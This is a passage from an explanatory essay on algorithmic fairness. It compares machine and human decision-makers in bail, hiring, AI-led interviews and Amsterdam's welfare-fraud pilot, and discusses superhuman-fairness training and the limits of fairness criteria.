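The machine beats the panel on all seven levels but on only two of the four gaps, so it is not superhuman on this list. It would be superhuman if the list left out the last two rows. A developer who writes the list after seeing the results can often get the verdict they want, so the list should be settled beforehand.

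Superhuman fairness is possible only where people fall short of what the impossibility theorem allows, usually because they predict badly. If a panel already made the best available trade-off, no machine could dominate it. Some very bad panels can't be dominated either. Suppose a panel flags people by lottery, choosing exactly 40% of those with the outcome and 40% of those without it in both groups. It is wrong about 48% of people, but the gaps between groups in shares flagged and in error rates are all zero. When base rates differ, only a useless rule can match that, so no useful machine is superhuman against this panel on a list of measures that includes those gaps.

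### How the machine learns

A developer can't easily train a machine to maximize γ directly, because γ changes in jumps. If the machine narrowly loses a comparison, a small improvement may leave γ where it was, and the training program gets no sign that it is moving in the right direction. Memarrast and colleagues instead minimize a smoother quantity called *subdominance*. For each measure it is

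max(0, α_k × [f_k(machine) − f_k(human)] + 1)

The number α_k sets a safety margin of 1/α_k. If the machine is better by at least this margin, the subdominance is zero. At a tie it is 1, and it rises as the machine falls further behind. The total is the sum over all measures, averaged over the sets of human decisions. Each set that the machine fails to match on some measure adds more than 1 before averaging, so the total is at least the share of sets it fails to match.

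The paper uses four measures: total error, the gap between groups in the share flagged, the larger of the gaps in the two error rates, and the larger of the gaps in positive and negative predictive values. Suppose each has a margin of five points, so α is 20. Against the panel, the machine's subdominance is zero for total error and for predictive values, 2 for the share flagged (20 × 0.05 + 1), and about 2.4 for error rates. The total is about 4.4.

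Training repeats four steps until the results stop improving:

1. The model, a simple logistic regression, gives each person a probability of being flagged. The program draws a set of decisions from these probabilities, for the same people that a set of human decisions covers.
2. For each measure, the program ranks the human sets from best to worst and calculates the margin that makes the subdominance smallest, with a small penalty on large values of α.
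3. It adds up the subdominance of the decisions it drew.
4. It adjusts the model so that decisions with high subdominance become less likely.

The procedure sets weights without anyone choosing them, because α determines how heavily it penalizes a one-point shortfall on each measure. In the COMPAS experiment, the program set α to 82.5 for total error and 3.15 for the error-rate gap, so a point of total error counted 26 times as much as a point of that gap. The program derives these values from how well the reference decisions score on each measure. Memarrast and colleagues explain that α tends to be large where those decisions are already good and hard to beat. The habits of past decision-makers therefore help determine which measures get the most weight, and it isn't obvious that they should.

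If the machine falls short of the full margin on at least one measure for 2 of 50 human sets, it should still dominate at least 96% of new sets on average. This guarantee holds only if training finds the best possible solution and the achievable combinations of measures form a convex set (roughly, one without dents). Memarrast and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic for complex models such as neural networks.

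### Experiments without human decisions

The 2023 experiments used two standard datasets. Adult records whether each of 45,222 people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and the groups compared were men and women. The other dataset covered 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, grouped by race. Half of each dataset was kept for the final test.

No people made the "human" decisions. Memarrast and colleagues divided the other half of the data at random into two equal parts, trained an existing fairness algorithm on one part, and recorded its decisions about the other. They did this 50 times for each dataset, which gave 50 reference sets. To imitate human error, they also ran a version in which they first flipped 20% of the recorded outcomes and group memberships at random. The table gives the percentage of reference sets that each method beat on all four measures:

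| Method | Adult, no noise | Adult, 20% noise | COMPAS, no noise | COMPAS, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance training | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Hsu and colleagues' method | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Hardt and colleagues' method, for demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Hardt and colleagues' method, for equalized odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |

The 96% is probably a little too high. According to another table in the paper, the model beat only 94% of those reference sets on demographic parity, so it can't have beaten more than 94% on all four measures.

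The new method did best overall, but in the noise-free COMPAS test both versions of Hardt and colleagues' much older method also beat every reference set, so that was an easy test. The percentages also don't show how much better a method is than the reference sets. In the same test, the older method's version for equalized odds had an error-rate gap of 6.0 points, compared with 12.5 for the new method. The older version was also slightly more accurate and had a smaller gap in predictive values, and the two were practically level on shares flagged. Both scored 100%, so a developer who checked only whether a method was "superhuman" would have had no reason to look for the better one.

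On Adult, slightly more noise in the reference decisions brought the method to 100%, as one would expect when the decisions it is compared with get worse. Random noise is also a poor imitation of prejudice, because it flips everyone's records at the same rate, while a panel that dislikes one group makes mistakes in a consistent direction.

Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their method. First, if people can agree on a trade-off, a machine trained for that trade-off should do better than one trained to beat noisy human decisions. Second, the method doesn't account for any kind of fairness left out of its chosen measures. Third, it assumes that the human decisions are well-intentioned attempts at a reasonable trade-off. If they aren't, a machine could beat them on every measure and still not be fair enough. The paper nevertheless argues that, for many tasks, frequently outperforming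 people on all relevant measures "may be sufficient for replacing human decision-makers". The third limit seriously qualifies that claim, since institutions are most tempted to replace people whose decisions have been bad. The experiments could not have shown whether superhuman fairness justifies using a machine, because that is a moral question.

Memarrast and colleagues planned a test with decisions made by people, but none seems to have been published. The closest test, from Ziebart's group, was not about fairness. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) used subdominance to train programs on recordings of non-expert players landing a simulated spacecraft. The players averaged 173 points. One version of the program averaged 193, and the other four averaged 6 or less. This shows that the method can learn from real human behaviour, though not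 reliably. Landing a spacecraft also has a score that everybody accepts, unlike fairness.

That paper has an idea worth borrowing for fairness. Shah and colleagues divide the rate at which their program dominates the demonstrations by the rate at which one demonstration dominates another. Competent judges with different priorities will seldom dominate each other, because each will be better on some metric, so a machine that dominates 30% of judges might be impressive.

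### Lower error rates with wider gaps

The machine produces fewer false negatives than the panel in both groups, but the improvement is larger in group A, so the gap in false negative rates widens from 23 to 30 points. If the flag is a loan, the machine lends to 400 of the 500 reliable borrowers in group A, where the panel lent to 350. In group B it lends to 160 of the 320, up from 150. The gap in shares flagged also widens, but for a different reason. In group B the machine approves ten more people who repay and 60 fewer who default, so the group gets fewer loans in total.

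Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, set out how different views of fairness judge such cases. In their framework, one outcome is clearly better than another only if both groups have lower error and the gap between them is smaller. On false negatives, neither the panel nor the machine is clearly better in this sense:

- A utilitarian, who wants the lowest total error, prefers the machine, because it turns away 260 reliable borrowers instead of 320.
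- A Rawlsian, who wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible, also prefers the machine, because group B's rate falls from 53.1% to 50%.
- A strict egalitarian, who cares only about the gap, prefers the panel.

Three of the four measures in *Superhuman Fairness* are gaps between groups. The fourth, total error, combines the groups, so it doesn't show how either one fares. An earlier version of the paper tried five measures, but the ones not among these four were also gaps, in false positive and false negative rates.

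This emphasis can lead to strange results in training. Suppose the machine stops flagging 50 of group A's 500 high scorers, chosen at random. It now flags 45% of group A, so the gap in shares flagged falls to 25 points, equal to the panel's. The false negative rate in group A rises to 28%, which narrows the gap in false negative rates to 22 points. Total error rises to 21.5%, still well below the panel's 28.5%. The machine now matches or beats the panel on all eleven measures in the table above, and with the same five-point margins its subdominance falls from 4.4 to about 1.9. It has become superhuman by refusing loans to 40 more people who would have repaid, and nobody in group B has benefited.

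This is levelling down, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes as an avoidable harm. The harm is limited here because group A still does better than under the panel. But the only people clearly better off with the superhuman machine than with the other machine are the ten it saves from a loan they could not repay. Raising group B's approvals instead doesn't work with these scores. To reduce the false negative gap to the panel's 23 points, the machine would have to approve about 110 low scorers in group B, of whom 88 would default. The gap in predictive values would then be about 21 points, twice the panel's.

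Liang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a common problem. They prove that when an algorithm is allowed to use group membership, every outcome worth considering gives the worse-off group its lowest possible error, so the only way to narrow the gap is to raise the other group's error. When the algorithm is not allowed to use group membership, narrowing the gap may require raising both groups' errors. A concern for fairness can justify this only if one group has the higher error even under the algorithm that is most accurate for it. Their model sets no limit on how many people an algorithm can flag, so it fits diagnosis better than college admissions, where places are limited.

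A safer list would include each group's error rates as well as the gaps, and the results should show how each changed. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a statistical test for such a list. The test checks whether some alternative to an existing algorithm is more accurate for both groups and has a smaller gap. The analyst looks for a promising alternative in one part of the data and checks it on the rest. A lucky split could make an alternative look better than it is, so the analyst repeats this with several random splits and takes the median p-value, which must be below half the usual significance level.

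Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to data on the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. They found that a hospital could substantially reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. Such findings matter in US law, where a policy that burdens one group more than another can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. An auditor could run the same test with a human panel in place of the existing algorithm, provided the outcomes of the people the panel judged are known. This would be stricter than counting how many comparisons a machine wins, because it can win one by chance.

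### What a longer list can and cannot rule out

Adding measures to the list cannot fully remove the second limit, that the machine ignores any measure not on it. Smola and Smola's "Pokémon theorem", named after the slogan of a game in which players try to catch every creature, shows that some criterion off the list is always violated as long as the groups' data differ.

Suppose people can score 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and a rule flags only those who score 0.8. In one group, 30% score 0.8, 40% score 0.5 and 30% score 0.2. In the other, the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The rule flags 30% of each group, so demographic parity holds. But the average score is 0.50 in the first group and 0.44 in the second, which violates a criterion of equal average scores.

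This can happen because the three shares have to meet only two conditions, that they add up to 100% and that the top one is 30%. That leaves one share free to differ. In general, m criteria impose m + 1 conditions, so if there are at least m + 2 kinds of people, two groups can pass every test on the list without being alike. Records with dozens of features describe far more kinds of people than any regulator's list has criteria.

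If there are only a few kinds of people, a short list of fairness criteria is enough. With three possible scores, requiring equal shares at 0.8 and at 0.5 forces the groups to have the same distribution of scores. Even with richer data, most of the difference between groups may lie in a few directions. Smola and Smola measured how much of that difference remained undetected as they added criteria that a computer picked to capture the most variation in the data. On COMPAS, the undetected difference was too small to measure after two criteria. The standard fairness metrics are not chosen this way and may miss more.

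Even an infinitely long list of fairness criteria doesn't always help. Calibration amounts to infinitely many criteria, one for every way of weighting the scores, but all of them depend only on scores and outcomes. Two groups can have the same base rate, the same score distribution and the same error rates at every threshold, and still differ in everything the score leaves out.

The theorem does not establish that anyone has been wronged, because the further criterion may concern only whether applicants in one group have longer commutes on average, or more often have a middle name. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether the difference matters "depends on the application". Their theorem also covers criteria that compare only the groups' features, not the decisions made about them. A judge and a machine that see the same two groups violate such a criterion equally, so it can't be a reason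 to prefer either.

For a comparison of people and machines, the more relevant worry is that a machine could beat people on every measure on the list and do worse on one that isn't on it. The theorem doesn't prove this, but it will usually be true. The machine in the example is wrong about 400 people. If the panel was right about some of them, a critic can define a measure that covers only those people, and the panel will do better on it. This measure is meaningless if those people are an arbitrary collection, but it may be the most important one if they are mostly single mothers or people with disabilities.

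Whether a missing criterion matters therefore depends on the complaint behind it. Unequal false negative rates give reliable borrowers in the worse-treated group a complaint against the bank, but a difference in commutes gives nobody a complaint unless the machine uses it to refuse them a job. Hedden's coin example shows that even a well-known criterion can be violated without anyone being treated unfairly, so a criterion needs an argument before it goes on the list. Including too many criteria also causes problems. Smola and Smola compare the difference between the groups to a budget that a designer can spend on prediction or on satisfying criteria, and warn against spending it on criteria that matter little for the decision at hand. They suggest, for example, that error rates could be the priority in criminal justice and selection rates in hiring. When a machine is compared with human decision-makers,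 a pointless criterion can also disqualify a machine that would have treated both groups better.

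## How machine decisions compare with human ones

Testing for superhuman fairness requires knowing how often people make mistakes and which groups those mistakes harm. Memarrast and colleagues avoided this step by simulating the human decision-makers. Other researchers have compared machines with real judges, recruiters and caseworkers, but the human record is incomplete because the decision often determines whether anybody learns the outcome.

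### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the recorded outcome.

Court records show only some of the errors that judges make. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and jails the other 20. Of the 80 released, 20 fail to return to court, and these are the judge's false negatives. The record does not show how many of the jailed defendants would have returned, so nobody can calculate the judge's false positive rate. Nobody can calculate the false negative rate either, because it requires the total number of defendants who would have failed to return, including those in jail.

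A machine that learns from the same record can also go wrong. Stanford Engineering's *Which is more fair* gives the example of a judge who notices that a defendant's family has come to court. If judges release defendants with long criminal records only when their families turn up, such defendants may look fairly safe in the data. A machine without data on the families would then release too many of them. Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

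Differences between judges offer a partial way around this. Many courts assign cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 of them fail to return, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 and 20 fail to return. Because the court knows what happened to all 80, a researcher can test what would have happened if the machine had detained the 20 it rates riskiest. If 12 of those 20 failed to return, the machine would have released 60 defendants, as the strict judge did, but with 8 failures instead of 12.

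The lenient judge chose the first 20 people to detain, so this test compares a strict judge with a lenient judge and a machine working together, rather than with the machine alone. It also can't show whether the machine would have been right to release anyone the lenient judge detained.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the differences in judges' release rates to estimate what share of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Suppose 20% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70% of defendants, 24% when they release 80%, and 28% when they release 90%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 32%. Out of every 100 defendants, a judge who releases 80 therefore releases 19.2 (24% of 80) of the 32 who would commit misconduct, or 60%, and 60.8 of the 68 who would not, or 89%. Repeating the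 calculation for each race shows whether white and Black defendants who would behave alike have the same chance of release.

The answer depends on the last stretch of the line, where there are no judges. If the line bends upwards there and the true figure is 36%, the same judge has released 53% and 95% instead of 60% and 89%. The method also fails if some judges get riskier defendants than others. Arnold and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing judges who work in the same court at the same time. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a 2018 paper, warns that when experts agree about a kind of case, its outcome may never appear in the data, however many judges there are.

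### Bail decisions in New York City

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Their algorithm predicted this from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, without using race.

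The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, the algorithm detained as many people as the judges did but reduced failures to appear by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could detain 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. Both simulated results rely on the assumption that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The comparison of strict and lenient judges, which does not need that assumption, also favoured the algorithm.

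Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team then simulated versions of the algorithm with limits on the racial mix of the people it detained. About 49% of all defendants were Black.

| Who decides | Fall in failures to appear | Black share of people detained | Hispanic share of people detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Algorithm, no limit | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Algorithm, same racial mix as the judges | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
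| Algorithm, equal release rates for each race | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

With no limit on the racial mix of detainees, the algorithm predicted who would return better than the judges did but detained slightly more Black defendants. Requiring it to match the judges' racial mix barely reduced its improvement over them, and requiring demographic parity reduced that improvement by only 1.7 percentage points. Under these requirements, defendants of different races face different thresholds.

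Arnold and colleagues examined whether judges treat equally risky defendants equally, which detention rates alone cannot show. They studied 595,186 New York cases from the same period, decided by 268 judges. The judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, defined as failing to appear or being arrested again, the gap was still 4.2 points by the most conservative estimate. About 87% of the judges treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently, and stricter judges had larger gaps.

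In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), the same three economists applied their method to an algorithm like the one Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team had built. The algorithm did not use race, and they set its threshold to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges. It would have released white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and 7.9 points more often among defendants with the same misconduct potential. A simpler model, similar to risk tools that courts already use, had a gap of 6.7 points, and both were worse than the judges by this measure.

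The 7.9 points combine two gaps. Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among those who would not, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the measured discrimination was therefore extra leniency towards risky white defendants, rather than extra detention of harmless Black ones. A test of equal opportunity might have missed this discrimination because it covers only the harmless defendants.

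A smaller gap also does not always mean better judgement, since a judge who released people by lottery would have no gap. Arnold and colleagues found that human judges had less precise information about Black defendants' risk, which made the judges' racial gap smaller than it would otherwise have been. They also found evidence of racial bias, so the imprecise information does not excuse the gap that remained.

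The algorithm's gap was avoidable. It arose because white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct had systematically different records. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, measured those differences and removed them from the data the algorithm used. This eliminated the measured discrimination. Correcting for the missing outcomes also made the predictions more accurate.

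Researchers can also deal with missing outcomes by asking people to make predictions about old cases whose outcomes are known. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid did this and found that people with no legal training predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was especially large when people were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people predict reoffending in a courtroom.

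### Language models that screen applicants

Research on hiring mostly avoids the problem of missing outcomes by not using outcomes. In a *correspondence experiment*, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of identity, usually the name, and count the replies. These experiments have found discrimination by people for decades. The largest recent one in the United States sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. It found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

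Researchers now ask the same kind of question about large language models (the systems behind chatbots), which many employers use to screen résumés. In an early University of Washington audit, three résumé-ranking models favored white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. Most audits from 2025 and 2026 found different results, which also conflict with each other.

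Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the design of the 83,000-application experiment most closely. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, favoured white-associated names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women.

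Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, perhaps because developers now train models to avoid the old biases. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suggest the same cause for a slight preference for women and non-white candidates. But Gao and colleagues' audit includes only one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which behaved differently in another experiment. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises that experiment, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women about 0.45 points more than men with the same qualifications. It scored Black women above white women but Black men below white men, so averaging the scores by race would partly hide the racial differences.

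The task therefore matters as well as the model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that varied sex and ethnic background. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. So a model could prefer a woman for an interview and still recommend paying her less than a man.

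Part of that salary gap came from the wording. Keita and colleagues used adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, they varied the adjectives and the name separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The adjectives, which an applicant could change, accounted for the rest.

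Context can also create a bias that a simple audit does not detect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that an instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated bias in simple tests. They then kept the instruction but added details from a real company, such as a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. One model's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the company's statements about diversity made little difference to the bias.

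Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which one model changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. They reduced the bias more effectively by altering the model's internal calculations. For each input, they moved the part that represents race or sex to a neutral midpoint, which reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points, and usually under 1.

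The form of the choice also matters. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in situations such as a promotion or a mortgage application. Each pair appeared twice, with the sexes swapped. When being chosen was a benefit, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When it was a burden, such as a layoff, they picked the man 51.3% of the time, close to even. Ethnicity made almost no difference. In choices about a benefit, most models also tended to prefer the candidate listed first, which is unrelated to group membership but plainly unfair to the other person.

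These audits do not show whether language models are more or less biased than recruiters. Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points with a human gap of 1.6 points, which comes from the 83,000-application experiment and is adjusted for employer and type of job. The unadjusted human gap is 2.1 points, about the same as the model's. The newer models' gaps are mostly smaller than either human figure, but the realistic tests produced much larger gaps in the opposite direction.

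Percentage points can mislead here as well, because the same gap makes a bigger difference to applicants' relative chances when few succeed. In a 2004 experiment, applications with white-associated names had a reply rate 3.2 points higher than those with Black-associated names. That meant 50% more replies, because so few applications received any. If a model accepts half of all applicants, a 3.2-point gap means that one group is accepted only about 6% more often than the other.

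An audit that varies only names also misses bias based on anything it holds constant. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had less bias by sex and race but still had significant bias by educational background. A preference for certain universities could disadvantage a whole group even if the model ignored names. These experiments can't measure false positive rates, false negative rates or predictive values, because nobody in them takes up a job.

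Finally, researchers mostly test general-purpose models with instructions they wrote themselves, and commercial products may behave differently. Some evidence about products may come from the courts. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

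### Job interviews led by AI

A large experiment in the Philippines compared people and machines in a narrower role, interviewing real job applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company. The company received 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level customer service postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 of these to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

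The AI only conducted interviews. Human recruiters assessed every applicant's interview and test results and decided whom to hire. Contrary to professional recruiters' predictions, applicants who had spoken to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be employed after 30 days, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

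The last two figures are shares of all applicants, not of the people hired. Starts rose by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, so the AI interviews led to more hires who stayed, but a person who started was about equally likely to stay in either group. Performance records, which existed for only some of the hires, showed no meaningful difference either.

In a survey from the experiment, applicants who had spoken to the AI reported gender discrimination about half as often as those who had spoken to a person, Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. If applicants felt better treated, that is a real benefit. But the result is only suggestive evidence of fairness, because an applicant can't usually see how an interviewer treated everyone else, and people made the hiring decisions in both groups. Comparing offers to equally qualified men and women would test fairness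 more directly.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the assessments themselves. In its field experiment, applicants recorded answers to interview questions without an interviewer present. Human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. This counts in the AI's favour, but an assessment can be free of these biases and still have different error rates for men and women.

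### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

In 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described Amsterdam's unusually careful attempt to build a fair system. Smart Check, a model, was meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation for possible fraud or error. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more equally than its caseworkers did.

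Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefit claims. The developers left out sex, nationality, age and obvious substitutes for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. For fairness, the city concentrated on giving applicants from different groups the same chance of a wrongful flag, meaning an investigation that found nothing wrong. This standard is close to equal false positive rates.

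The first version failed this test. It wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, although it had no information about nationality. The developers then *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. Cases in which people from non-Western backgrounds had made serious errors counted for less, and those involving people from Western backgrounds counted for more. On historical data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate.

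The city then tried the model on new applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. Amsterdam abandoned the project after the model also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was not much better at finding applications with real problems.

Selective labels may be part of the explanation. The training data covered only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. They probably differed from the next year's applicants, so a weighting that balanced errors among them would not necessarily do so among the applicants. The developers had also aimed the correction at nationality, so it did not prevent a gap between men and women. Because the pilot was short and its numbers were small, the exact size of each gap is uncertain.

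Amsterdam's failure means that the city had no good reason to replace its caseworkers' selections with the model's, though it does not prove that the caseworkers were fair. A test on historical data had suggested that the bias was gone, and only the live pilot showed that it was not.

### Comparing like with like

In a fair comparison, the person and the machine judge the same cases and flag the same number of people. Otherwise, the stricter one will have more false positives even if both are equally good at judging risk. The researcher must also know the outcomes or have a defensible way of estimating them. The New York studies come closest to meeting these conditions.

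In Amsterdam, we know whether an application was faulty only if it was investigated. That is enough to compare how often the caseworkers' flags and the model's flags were correct, but not to compare false negative rates, because nobody knows how many faulty applications both missed. For résumé audits, the closest human comparison comes from different jobs, employers and years.

| Measure | Setting | Machine compared with people |
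|---|---|---|
| Failures to appear, at the same detention rate | New York bail | Better |
| Gap in release rates at equal risk, standard algorithm | New York bail | Worse (7.9 points against 4.2) |
| Gap in release rates at equal risk, corrected algorithm | New York bail | Better |
| Effect of a name on getting an interview | Language-model audits | Unsettled, and often in the opposite direction |
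| Job offers after an interview | Customer service jobs | More offers with the AI interviewer |
| Performance of the people hired | Customer service jobs | No detectable difference |
| Finding faulty applications | Amsterdam welfare | Little or no better |

None of these studies covers a full list of accuracy and fairness measures, so none establishes superhuman fairness in the strict sense. The corrected New York algorithm is the most promising candidate, but the impossibility proofs apply to it. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Because these base rates differ, an imperfect algorithm with equal error rates for both groups must have unequal predictive values. If the judges' predictive values are closer to equal than the algorithm's, the algorithm beats them on some measures but not all.

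## Whether machines receive more deference than people

A machine and a person with the same error rates can do different amounts of harm if people question one of them more readily than the other. This is the basis of an argument for holding machines to a stricter standard of fairness:

1. People check, question or appeal a machine's decisions less than a person's.
2. They therefore correct fewer of the machine's errors.
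3. Equal measured bias therefore does more harm when it comes from a machine.
4. The machine should therefore meet a stricter standard.

The first premise is that machines receive more *deference* than people. Deference here means accepting a decision-maker's output without checking it, or giving it more weight than its reliability warrants. Showing that people follow biased software isn't enough to support the premise, because they might follow a biased colleague just as readily. The level of deference may also differ between the officials who receive the advice, the people it concerns, the general public, and institutions such as courts.

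Critics of algorithms argue that institutions use them differently from human decision-makers. Institutions often provide no way to appeal, because they assume that software is objective. Officials who are allowed to overrule a score may not understand the probabilities behind it, or may not feel comfortable overruling it. Software is also cheap, so one system can repeat the same bias in a huge number of cases, and poor people are more likely than rich people to face a machine instead of getting personal attention.

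Only the lack of appeals and people's reluctance to overrule the machine are matters of deference. Scale can do harm even if everybody checks the machine carefully. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only 0.8% of good applicants, but if they all use the same software, they all reject the same 20%. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil describes a student with bipolar disorder who applied for summer work bagging groceries and was rejected by every store, all of which used the same psychological test.

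### Officials who receive advice

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using hiring software said they did not reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this review works by asking 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped hide the experiment's purpose. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to take two from one group and one from the other.

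The first round had no recommendations. The next three, in random order, had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models. These were the results for the eight high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants chose two white candidates |
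|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor did not ignore them. When the recommendations were severely biased towards non-white candidates, they chose two white candidates 44.6 percentage points less often than people who saw no recommendations.

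The 90% figure overstates the effect, because choosing "two white candidates" still left one place for somebody else. The white share of all the candidates chosen rose from about 50% to 63%, which is still a large change, and human review did little to prevent it.

But the experiment doesn't establish the first premise. Since the candidates were equally qualified, participants lost nothing by following the advice, and they may have used it to break a tie. Nobody received the same advice from a person, so we can't tell whether a colleague's recommendation would have had less influence.

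Professionals with money at stake followed the machine much less closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. Personnel staff earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at adding numbers, and bankers earned more if the applicant had returned more money in a lending game.

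About a third of the participants decided alone. The others saw grades from either a "generic" model, which used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" model, which used neither attribute. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either model, but not very likely to follow either. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this weak influence still changed whom they chose. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and participants who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

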